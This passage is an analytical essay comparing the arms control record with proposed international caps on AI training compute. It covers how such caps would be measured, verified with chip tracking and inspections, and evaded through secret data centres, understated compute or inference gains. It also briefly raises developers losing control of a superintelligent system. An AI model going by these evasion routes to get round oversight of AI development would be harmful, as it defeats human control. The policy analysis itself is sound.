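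Other arms limits are harder for Downs and colleagues to explain. Under the INF Treaty, the two superpowers destroyed 2,692 missiles, and both apparently stayed within the ban for about fifteen years. The treaty would count as shallow if Gorbachev no longer wanted the missiles, but nobody can observe what he would have done without it. Downs and colleagues concede that their measure of depth is crude, and anyone who adjusts it after seeing the outcome can fit it to almost any case.

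A treaty can also fail when its members largely comply with it. Chayes and Chayes cite the whaling convention, whose members kept to their quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. The superpowers likewise observed the SALT I limit on launchers but put more warheads on each missile.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Any state can prove that it is complying if it allows enough inspection. Coe and Vaynman ask why states usually refuse, and answer with a model of two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other monitors it.

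A slightly simplified version uses five quantities. Let q be the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, d the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, B the benefit that a cheat loses when the deal collapses, G the advantage that the new weapons bring, and c the cost of trying. The deal collapses whether the attempt succeeds or the other side detects it, so the state complies if

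q × B + (1 − q) × d × B ≥ q × G − c.

Suppose B is 10, G is 50 and c is 1. The other side must detect at least 33 per cent of failed attempts if an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, and at least 88 per cent if the chance is 20 per cent. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, because inspectors learn things unrelated to the treaty, such as where a base is weakly defended. If they learn too much, their own government may prefer to attack or build up rather than keep the bargain. A deal is possible only if some level of access satisfies both requirements. In the example, a state that could safely allow at most 60 per cent detection could make the first deal but not the second. If satellites and spies already provide enough detection,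 the states don't need inspectors and can avoid this problem.

In the model, if inspection revealed only violations, states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the other side would be no worse off than without one. The model also implies that a skilled nuclear state needs closer monitoring under a limit of zero warheads than under a limit of 100, because a few hidden warheads matter far more when nobody else has any. Evidence of a violation is easier to recognise under a ban than under a ceiling, but missing a violation is more dangerous.

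British records from between the wars support the argument. In 1932 the Admiralty thought it "clearly unnecessary" to inspect foreign navies for the number of their ships or the size of their guns. Inspectors could have caught smaller excesses of tonnage, but the Admiralty considered these marginal. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit any, partly to hide its weakness from France. Its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and ministers feared that the French would discover how little Britain's promise to defend them was worth.

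Iraq's secrecy also protected Saddam Hussein personally. The office that hid its weapons programmes also guarded him, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Inspecting either would have helped the Americans who were trying to organise his overthrow. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could avoid this problem by reporting only whether a state was complying. They add that the CIA had penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq, which shows how hard it is to make such a promise credible. They also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between inspection and security, but that is less certain, because the American government might have wanted to remove Saddam anyway.

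The negotiations on medium-range missiles are the best evidence for the theory, but they also expose a weakness in it. Talks failed in 1983 and succeeded in 1987, partly because the Americans designed less intrusive inspections. Soviet leaders had also decided that their generals were mostly hiding incompetence, not military secrets. The missiles and factories had hardly changed, but the leaders had changed their minds about what inspectors might see.

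The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argued in the late 1990s that deciding how much verification is adequate is a political judgement. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics causes trouble only because the trade-off between verification and secrecy is usually severe, so neither side will accept enough inspection to satisfy the other's hawks. The dispute over the 150-kiloton test limit fits Gallagher's argument better. Seismologists could gather most of their evidence from abroad without exposing any Soviet secrets, but American officials who opposed a full test ban still found it inadequate.

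That dispute raises another difficulty for Coe and Vaynman's model, in which the monitoring state may miss a violation but never sees one that did not happen. They say that a modest number of false alarms would not change their results. A large number would change them, because a state that expects to be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply.

### Telling weapons from civilian goods

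Two properties of a technology strongly affect how severe the trade-off is. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military use from its civilian use. When the two look alike, the other parties need to inspect more closely. The second is how far armed forces and the civilian economy have integrated the technology. When they use it everywhere, close inspection will reveal many unrelated secrets.

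Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets during the 1960s. At the start of that decade, the Soviet Union launched missiles and satellites with the same boosters from similar pads. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it wanted inspectors at both missile and space launch sites, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and used well-known launch sites. The Americans no longer needed inspectors to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of SALT I, but the change in the rockets probably mattered too, because American satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962.

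States can accept inspectors even when the military and civilian versions of a technology look the same, as they have with nuclear plants. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's army or most of its industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but not that they would expose the country's other defences.

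Warships have the opposite combination. They are easy to distinguish from merchant ships, but inspectors in a shipyard could learn a great deal about a navy. The naval powers therefore set limits on things they could observe from outside the shipyards.

Agreements are rarest for technologies with both problems, such as cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, satellites since the 1970s and modern biotechnology. Only biotechnology has a global treaty banning its use for weapons, and that treaty has no inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that could meet a satellite to repair it could also disable it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it.

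Chemical weapons do not fit the scheme neatly. Armies use them for few purposes, but the chemical industry supplies most of the economy, and it pressed negotiators to protect its trade secrets. Even so, the convention gives its inspectors wide formal powers. The two properties also explain which agreements states can negotiate better than they explain which ones states will keep. The Soviet Union, for example, built the Krasnoyarsk radar even though it was easy to identify.

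### What the weapon is worth

Lamberth and Scharre first ask whether states want a limit at all. Governments weigh a weapon's military value against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. Bullets that leave glass in the body cause needless suffering and give no military advantage, so armies lose nothing by banning them. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but states have come much closer to abolishing chemical weapons because they are less useful.

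Their other criteria concern whether a limit is workable. It should be clear, states should be able to comply and to check on each other, and few countries should need to agree. They find that complete bans, such as the one on landmines, have generally worked better than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. Limits on submarine warfare and on bombing from the air did badly in war because what they allowed depended on the target. The Cold War treaties had complicated rules too, but only two governments had to agree on them, and they applied in peacetime.

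The Soviet germ weapons programme fits this account poorly. The convention was an absolute ban on a horrible weapon of doubtful military value, and Lamberth and Scharre count such bans among the successes. Most members probably complied, but Soviet leaders evidently saw more value in the weapons, and the size of their programme makes it a large exception.

Governments also want different things from the same limit. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), by John Maurer, distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. This helps explain why a treaty can attract broad support and then lose it. By 2001 the American government saw more advantage in building defences than in restricting them.

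In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval can make an agreement possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings may then formalize them in a lightly monitored treaty, while those that expected deception may gamble on a treaty with intensive inspection. The INF Treaty, which followed Gorbachev's rise, looks like an example of such a gamble.

### Scoring verification

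Statistics could in principle settle some of these arguments, but most of the available numbers describe treaties and not the behaviour of their members. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, used a database at Uppsala University to score 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. They combined six features:

- the number of verification mechanisms
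- how deeply inspectors can look
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether inspections happen automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
- provisions on national technical means
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover

The scores give extra weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access, and somewhat less to automatic inspection and the stages covered. START I scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8, the INF Treaty at 53.7 and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme at 48.8. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.8. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were many exceptions. One was the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over each other's territory with cameras. It scored 36.5, above the average for agreements on more dangerous weapons.

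Wan and colleagues conclude that politics explains these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union could demand the same access from each other, while treaties among many states had weaker checks, even on equally dangerous weapons.

The study came out of a two-day event, and its ranking depends partly on its choice of weights, which readers can change. A more basic limitation is that it scores the treaties' provisions, not compliance. The Seabed Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, scored only 13.8 but has no known violations. States gave up very little by accepting it, because submarines were a better place for the weapons. The INF Treaty scored four times as high, but Russia broke it after its inspections had ended, a change that a single score cannot capture.

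### The cases side by side

The ratings below are rough judgements. "Secrets at risk" means what a state would have exposed by allowing enough inspection to prove compliance.

| Limit | What was counted | Visible from outside | Secrets at risk | Gain from cheating | Response | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Versailles, 1919 | Men, weapons, ships | Partly | High, but Germany could not refuse | Small at first | Threats, then little | Mostly held until inspectors left; repudiated in 1935 |
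| Battleships, 1922 | Tonnage, guns | Yes | High | Small | None | Mostly held to 1936 |
| Cruisers, 1930 | Tonnage, guns | Number yes, weight no | High | Small | None | Japan and Italy cheated |
| Open-air nuclear tests, 1963 | Any explosion | Yes | Low | Small | Complaints about leaks | Held among the original parties |
| 150-kiloton limit, 1974 | Yield | Fairly well | Low | Moderate | Mistaken accusations | Probably held |
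| Biological weapons, 1972 | Purpose | No | High | Unclear | Private protest, visits | Broken on a huge scale |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers | Yes | Low | Small | Private talks | Held, but circumvented |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Interceptors, radars | Yes | Low | Small | United States blocked a new treaty | Radar demolished; United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missiles by range | Partly | Moderate | Moderate | Talks, then withdrawal | Broken by Russia |
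| New START, 2010 | Warheads, launchers | Launchers only | Moderate | Small | United States withheld data | Numbers largely held; expired in 2026 |
| Iraq's nuclear pledge, to 1991 | Declared material | Poorly | High | Large | Forced inspection after a war | Broken, then ended by force |
| North Korea's nuclear pledge | Declared material | Partly | High | Large | Aid in return for a freeze | Broken; bomb tested in 2006 |
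| Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | Weapons, factories | Partly | High | Moderate | Airstrikes, lost voting rights | Partly disarmed |
| Full test ban, 1996 | Any explosion | Large tests only | Moderate | Small for tiny tests | Accusations | Not in force; large tests rare |

These cases are famous partly because a state cheated, so the share of broken limits does not show how often states break arms treaties in general.

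The limits on battleships, missile launchers and open-air nuclear tests mostly held. This fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation, because other states could see violations without sending inspectors. It fits the explanation from Downs and colleagues equally well, because each limit left an attractive substitute. Navies built cruisers, missile forces added warheads and weapons scientists tested underground. Since both explanations fit all three cases, the cases cannot show which is right.

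A better test compares promises by the same government. In the spring of 1972 the Soviet Union signed both the ban on biological weapons and SALT I. It broke the ban but kept to SALT I's ceiling on missile launchers. The leaders and the rival were the same in both cases, but the United States could photograph silos and could not see inside laboratories. The United States could also have answered extra Soviet silos by building more missiles, whereas it had already given up germ weapons unconditionally, so Soviet leaders risked no race by making them. Since SALT I was both easier to check and backed by the threat of a response in kind, this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

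The ABM Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed on the same day as SALT I, fits neither explanation. The Soviet Union put a huge radar where the treaty prohibited it, apparently because the site was convenient. A government that weighed the chance of detection against the gain would not have done this for so little benefit. Soviet officials understood what the treaty required, but the violation still looks more like the bureaucratic failures that interested Chayes and Chayes than like a plan for military advantage.

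Iklé is most useful for explaining what happened after each violation was discovered. Pressure worked when the violator wanted something the other side could withhold. Germany gave way in 1921 to keep the Allies out of the Ruhr, and Gorbachev gave up the radar because he wanted a treaty on long-range missiles. Syria surrendered most of its declared chemicals to avoid airstrikes, though it hid others. The United States had no similar leverage over Russia in the dispute over the 9M729 missile.

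New START suggests that inspections are not the only reason limits hold. Russia appears to have stayed close to the limits for nearly six years after inspections stopped. Satellites could still count the launchers, and neither government seems to have wanted a rapid build-up, so inspections may have done little to keep the numbers down.

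## How a cap on AI would be measured, checked and evaded

A cap on AI, like a limit on missile launchers, would need to limit something that outsiders could count. Most proposals choose the amount of computing used to train a model.

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Training automatically adjusts the parameters until the model performs well. Compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a simple calculation such as adding two numbers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and the compute used in the most demanding runs has grown about fivefold a year. Using a finished model, called inference, also takes compute.

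Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. It rises when researchers find better model designs or training methods. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

### Why proposals limit compute

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a complete treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. Testing the finished model comes too late, because by then the forbidden system exists. Experts also lack an agreed test. Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that others can check against objective standards, and *AI Researchers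 Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable method can detect a harmful AI system in advance.

A developer can calculate compute before training starts, and outsiders can estimate it from

compute = number of chips × operations per second on each × seconds of training.

An H100, a widely used AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second when training goes well. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 10,000 of them a little over a day. Inspectors can look for the chips because they are expensive physical objects and developers need thousands of them for a leading model.

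Compute is a proxy for capability, much as tonnage was for naval power. A heavier ship could carry more guns and armour, and a model trained with more compute usually performs better. The counting rule also matters, as it did when the naval powers excluded fuel from standard displacement. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so the draft treaty counts the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer therefore cannot lower its count by changing the precision.

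### Finding the chips and checking their work

Designs for checking such a cap have become much more detailed since 2023, and all of them borrow from arms control. Calls for a cap have also multiplied. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). An online post, *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, describes the plan as "basically just an arms control deal".

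In 2023, Baker argued that governments should set up a limited inspection system for AI early and expand it when they have the political will, because the strongest nuclear inspection systems had all grown out of weaker ones. He considered building mechanisms into chips to help show what the chips had trained, and having inspectors visit to confirm that the chips were present and intact. He thought the difficulties of this approach would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed, but only if engineers first developed ways to check chips without exposing the owner's data.

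*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists the options and favours tracking chips over searching for data centres. Developers can link several smaller sites to train one model, so no single building need look suspicious. But the chips come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to producing them. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, much as INF inspectors checked missiles at the factory gate in Votkinsk.

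Inspectors would then have to establish what the chips were doing. One method in the catalogue, compute accounting, resembles the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material:

unexplained compute = what the chips could have done − what the owner can show they did.

Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. The declared accounts of computer use would have to be accurate to within a few per cent. In 30 days, 10,000 H100 chips can perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, so a forbidden run of 10^24 operations would use only about 4 per cent of their capacity. Breakdowns and idle time could easily produce a discrepancy of that size.

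A cruder method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Training currently requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so groups with slow outside links could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently take part in a large training run.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, organised the methods into six layers:

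- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- programmes that encourage and protect whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Like nuclear inspectors after Iraq, they treat checking declared activity and looking for undeclared activity as separate tasks. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. Suppose each had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation, and all six worked independently. The chance that at least one would catch it is

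1 − 0.6^6 = 0.95.

Nobody can rely on such a figure yet. Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of these technologies, and that states could probably evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The other three layers are available sooner, but whistleblowing and interviews depend on people who know about the violation, and intelligence often does too. If those people stay loyal or are too frightened to talk, all three may fail together, and the chance of detection could be closer to 40 per cent than to 95. The Soviet germ weapons programme went fourteen years under the ban without a senior defector.

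AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about simple methods. It argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. This is plausible at a site where inspectors are already present, but these methods would not help them find a site they didn't know about.

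### The draft treaty and a rival inspectorate

The 2025 draft treaty sets different rules according to how much compute a developer uses.

| Training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without a report |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The draft's main cap is about a hundredth of the compute used in today's largest training runs. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it. The Washington Treaty also set limits below existing levels, but navies could scrap their surplus battleships. Developers have released many of the larger AI models for anyone to download, so the draft limits only further training and does not try to remove existing models.

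Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared site open to inspectors. States would have 120 days to gather these chips into declared sites and list them. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Scher and colleagues give precedents for each article of their draft agreement. The lists of chips follow the Washington Treaty's lists of warships and START I's data on missile sites. Monitoring of chip factories follows the INF Treaty, and the cameras in data centres follow the IAEA's practice. Scher and colleagues caution that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work.

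The draft agreement's rule for challenge inspections is modelled on the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention but is weaker. An inspection under the convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, whereas the draft requires an executive council to approve it by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

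In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed avoiding such vetoes with a new international inspectorate that would monitor power grids, chip exports and patterns in cloud computing. An unexplained anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection, so no state would have to accuse another. In the treaties they studied, multilateral agreements used inspectors from an international institution about ten times as often as bilateral ones.

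Automatic triggers would need a definition of an anomaly, and a data centre's power use can change for many innocent reasons. An AI inspectorate could therefore face arguments like the one over Soviet test yields. It would also have trouble hiring, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### A cap that loosens by itself

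A fixed compute cap permits more capable models every year, because efficiency rises. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years a run at the cap is worth

g^t

times the original limit. The last column below shows how far a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall in two years to cancel out the gain.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a permitted run after two years | Cap needed after two years |
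| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 4 times the original limit | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 10^22 |

The compute needed to reach a given level of AI performance falls each year, but nobody knows precisely how fast. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, citing a 2024 study, gives a range of roughly 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared older models with newer ones that matched them using less compute. It found yearly reductions by factors of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but it had little data and called the method "quite unreliable".

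*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency rose about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. The two estimates are closer than they look, since over ten years they work out at 2.3-fold and 2.7-fold a year. It also found much smaller gains for small models, perhaps only 20-fold over the decade for a training run of 10^16 FLOP. A cap that kept models small might therefore slow efficiency gains, though a cap of 10^24 FLOP is probably too high to slow them much. Most of the gain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind current language models. Another such jump could surprise negotiators who had planned for a steady rate.

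These figures may also omit improvements made after the initial training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that such improvements add a further factor of 3 each year. If both gains continued under a cap, a training run at the limit would be worth 81 times the original limit after two years.

The *Myoko* and *Zara* cruisers and the battleship *Bismarck* were only 10 to 17 per cent over their limits. If efficiency triples every year, a developer gains 17 per cent in effective compute in about seven weeks without breaking any rule. Over two years the gain is ninefold, whereas two years of better ship design could not have made a 10,000-ton cruiser fight like a 90,000-ton one. The comparison is inexact, because nine times the effective compute does not make a model nine times as capable.

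Governments could lower the cap as efficiency rises, but someone would have to measure how fast it is rising. If they lowered the cap threefold each year while efficiency rose sixfold, the largest permitted run would still become twice as effective every year. After five years it would be equivalent to a run 32 times the original limit. Under the draft treaty, a technical body would test permitted models to track progress, and its director could lower the cap immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

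A compute cap loosens as AI developers learn to do more with the same compute, unless governments agree to lower it, whereas a tonnage limit stayed almost as strict without further agreement. The treaty could instead schedule reductions in advance and require agreement to stop them, although this might ban harmless work if efficiency rose more slowly than expected.

A falling cap would eventually become very hard to enforce. If it fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, an amount of computation that 16 unmonitored H100s can perform in a week. Governments would have to track ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

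They therefore also want to restrict research on more efficient training methods, ways to train across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Under their draft, any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would check the code. To look for secret research, the United States and China would interview scientists, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this feasible.

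A limit on AI research would resemble the ban on biological weapons more than the naval treaties. Inspectors would have to judge whether a scientist's work was likely to make general AI systems more capable, even though much permitted work would look similar. Even the biological weapons ban does not cover research. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

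### Old forms of evasion

States could try to get round a compute cap in most of the ways they have got round earlier limits.

| Form of evasion | Precedent | Equivalent under a compute cap | Main check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False declaration | Japan understated the weight of its *Mogami* cruisers | Understating the compute in a training run | Rerunning samples of the work |
| Undeclared site | Iraq's uranium plant at Tarmiya | A secret data centre | Chip sales records, intelligence |
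| Work moved abroad | Germany's flying school at Lipetsk | Training in a country outside the treaty | Export controls on chips |
| Civilian cover | Biopreparat's vaccine and drug research | Banned training presented as medical or scientific work | Inspectors who can examine the code |
| Staying just under a threshold | Japan's torpedo boats of under 600 tons | Groups of chips just too small to declare | Rules against combining or dividing groups |
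| Gains in what is not limited | Extra warheads on each missile after SALT I | More compute used after training | Limits on inference |
| A rush before the limit applies | Large American nuclear tests in 1974–76 | Large training runs before the treaty takes effect | A short delay before it does |
| Preparing a breakout | Cruisers designed to take bigger guns later | A stock of chips ready for a large run | Limits on chip production |

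Some ways of evading a cap on AI would breach the treaty, and others would only circumvent it. A secret data centre would clearly be a breach, and inspectors could look for one by comparing a state's list of chips with the manufacturers' sales records. UN inspectors in Iraq used foreign records in much the same way. China is developing its own chip industry and would control some of the sales records, so the other parties would have to rely more on monitoring its chip factories.

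The draft addresses evasion abroad better than the Versailles treaty did. It forbids states from funding, hosting, supervising or supplying banned research, so it would cover a company in one country that employed someone in another to run chips in a third. It also denies chips by default to countries outside the agreement.

Capability gains from inference would be harder to prevent, because a cap on training does not count the compute used to run a finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes new methods that make a model more capable by using more compute when it answers. A developer that had reached the training cap could use its remaining compute this way, much as the superpowers put more warheads on a fixed number of missiles.

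Scher and colleagues left most inference alone because they judged in August 2025 that existing models were not clearly able to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. AI systems have improved considerably since then. If models could do much of the research themselves, inspectors would need to know what each one was working on. Finding this out would be much harder than detecting training, and could expose users' private data and state secrets.

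### Catching a violation in time

The Soviet Union could demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar years after American satellites had found it. A trained model is a computer file, and once somebody has copied it, inspectors cannot prove that every copy is gone. To prevent a forbidden model from existing, the other parties need

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop the run < time to train.

The times below assume that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second without interruption. The drafters judged how easy each group is to find.

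| Number of H100s | How easy to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Difficult below this size | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years | 200 years |

A large data centre could exceed the cap within hours. Under the draft, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. It must admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision, but the council has no deadline for deciding. These procedures would be too slow to stop a run that only slightly exceeded the cap.

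The draft therefore relies on advance approval. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing before any run above 10^22 FLOP could start. The cap also leaves a margin of safety, since the drafters do not expect a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and 2025 methods to be dangerous. A secret run of 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 chips would take about four months, which might give the other parties time to stop it if they noticed early.

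Rising efficiency would shrink that margin. If efficiency tripled every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's runs of 10^26 after a little over four years. The same 10,000 chips would then need 28 hours instead of four months, and 1,000 chips, which inspectors might never find, would need 12 days.

Detecting a model after it was trained would still have some value. Running many copies of a model takes a lot of chips, so states that controlled the chip supply could limit how widely others used it. The draft also authorises sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. But the state that trained the model could already be using it while the others decided what to do.

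Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give much more warning. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what superintelligence requires. They accepted a shorter warning time and chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI systems.

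## Whether the arms control record applies to AI

People who draft AI treaties copy declarations, inspections and counting rules from arms control, but AI models may differ too much from missiles for these methods to work. Hardly anyone thinks states could limit AI in general, which hospitals, offices and armies already use. The dispute is mostly about whether states could limit the few projects that might lead to superintelligence.

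### Superintelligence as a separate project

One argument that arms control would apply well to AI is that the hardware is hard to hide. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, a great deal of electricity and chips from very few suppliers. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that a state could keep a superintelligence project secret, because its rivals could watch the construction, the power supply, the chip purchases and the researchers. States can already observe much of this with satellites and spies, so a treaty that relied on the same methods would expose few new secrets.

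Inspectors inside a building might expose more of a state's other secrets. Katzke and Futerman concede that this risk would probably prevent a treaty covering all AI, because its military and civilian uses look alike and both will be widespread. But they think that a superintelligence project would stand out by its size, and that no economy could depend on superintelligence before somebody had built it. A state could also protect its other secrets by running its military AI on chips kept away from the site where it trains its largest models.

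Such a project probably wouldn't stand out, though. Companies train their largest models to sell them, and the same model can write software, help a chemist and plan a military operation. A company close to superintelligence might describe its next training run as ordinary product development, and might sincerely believe it. Although superintelligence would be new, the economy already depends on the companies, chips and engineers that could produce it. Katzke and Futerman add that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. Both changes have already begun, so this argument for optimism will probably weaken with time.

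### A decisive lead as a reason to cheat

Americans who want their country to race for superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a rival with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument but conclude that the country should not race. If superintelligence were that powerful, a nuclear-armed rival might attack the data centres before the project finished. The developers might lose control of a system stronger than any army. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own government. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected its rival to.

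Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if

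10 × p > 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p),

which is true whenever p is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers, mediocre inspectors would be good enough. Katzke and Futerman also expect a treaty to need little enforcement, because the fear of war would deter most cheating.

The result depends heavily on the value of 2 for racing alone. A government that expected to control superintelligence and dominate its rivals would set that value much higher.

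| Value of racing alone | Confidence needed that the other side is holding back |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 11% |
| 8 | 33% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 or more | No level is enough |

In the last row, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments could agree on every fact about inspection and still disagree about a treaty, because one fears losing control more than the other does.

Katzke and Futerman give another example that shows how much this fear matters. Suppose the American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build one. A treaty could change that decision by reducing the chance that China builds one to below 10 per cent. But if the government put its own chance of losing control at only 1 per cent,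 inspectors would have to make it almost certain that China was complying.

Few states that cheated on arms treaties in the past century could hope to gain as much as a state that broke a cap on AI to build superintelligence. Japan's false declarations for the *Mogami* class gained it roughly one large cruiser. A state that expected superintelligence to put it beyond its rivals' reach would not fear punishment afterwards, so its rivals would have to catch it before it succeeded.

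Cooperation in a trust dilemma can also break down because of a mistake. Many Soviet germ weapons scientists wrongly believed that the United States was cheating too. In a trust dilemma, that belief would be reason enough to cheat.

### Parity and the state that is ahead

Daley thinks negotiators can learn from the arms control record how to verify an AI agreement, but can't conclude from it that rivals will want one. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on parity. The United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other, and a modest lead in missiles would not have changed that. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the trailing state would welcome monitoring, but the leading state would have little reason to accept it.

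The pace of AI research makes this worse. A battleship took years to build and stayed in service for decades, so negotiators in 1922 could predict what they were limiting. AI developers can change their methods within months, and a government might hope that the next change would make its lead permanent.

The American debate offers some evidence that the country in the lead will hesitate to slow down. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she infers from American policy that the real answer is "the larger, the better". She notes that Chinese models had consistently been months behind American ones for a year, yet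 Americans still spoke of China as catching up. If a government never feels far enough ahead, it will never be willing to slow down.

However, rivals have signed limits even when one side had an advantage. The United States accepted naval limits in 1922 although it could have won a shipbuilding race, and froze its missile launchers in 1972 although it was ahead in putting multiple warheads on each missile. Neither advantage could have ended the rivalry permanently, so these examples are reassuring only if a lead in AI is also temporary. American leads in AI have been short so far, but they could last longer if AI systems take over much of the research, since whoever had the best systems could then improve them fastest.

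Daley's own proposal rests on the hopeful assumption that neither side expects a small lead to last. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. AI companies and cloud providers would keep records that nobody could secretly alter, and a joint secretariat would compare these with lists of chips and ask for access if something did not match. Both countries could still train models of any size, so they would give up less than under a cap. They would also gain less, because each would get only warning of what the other was doing.

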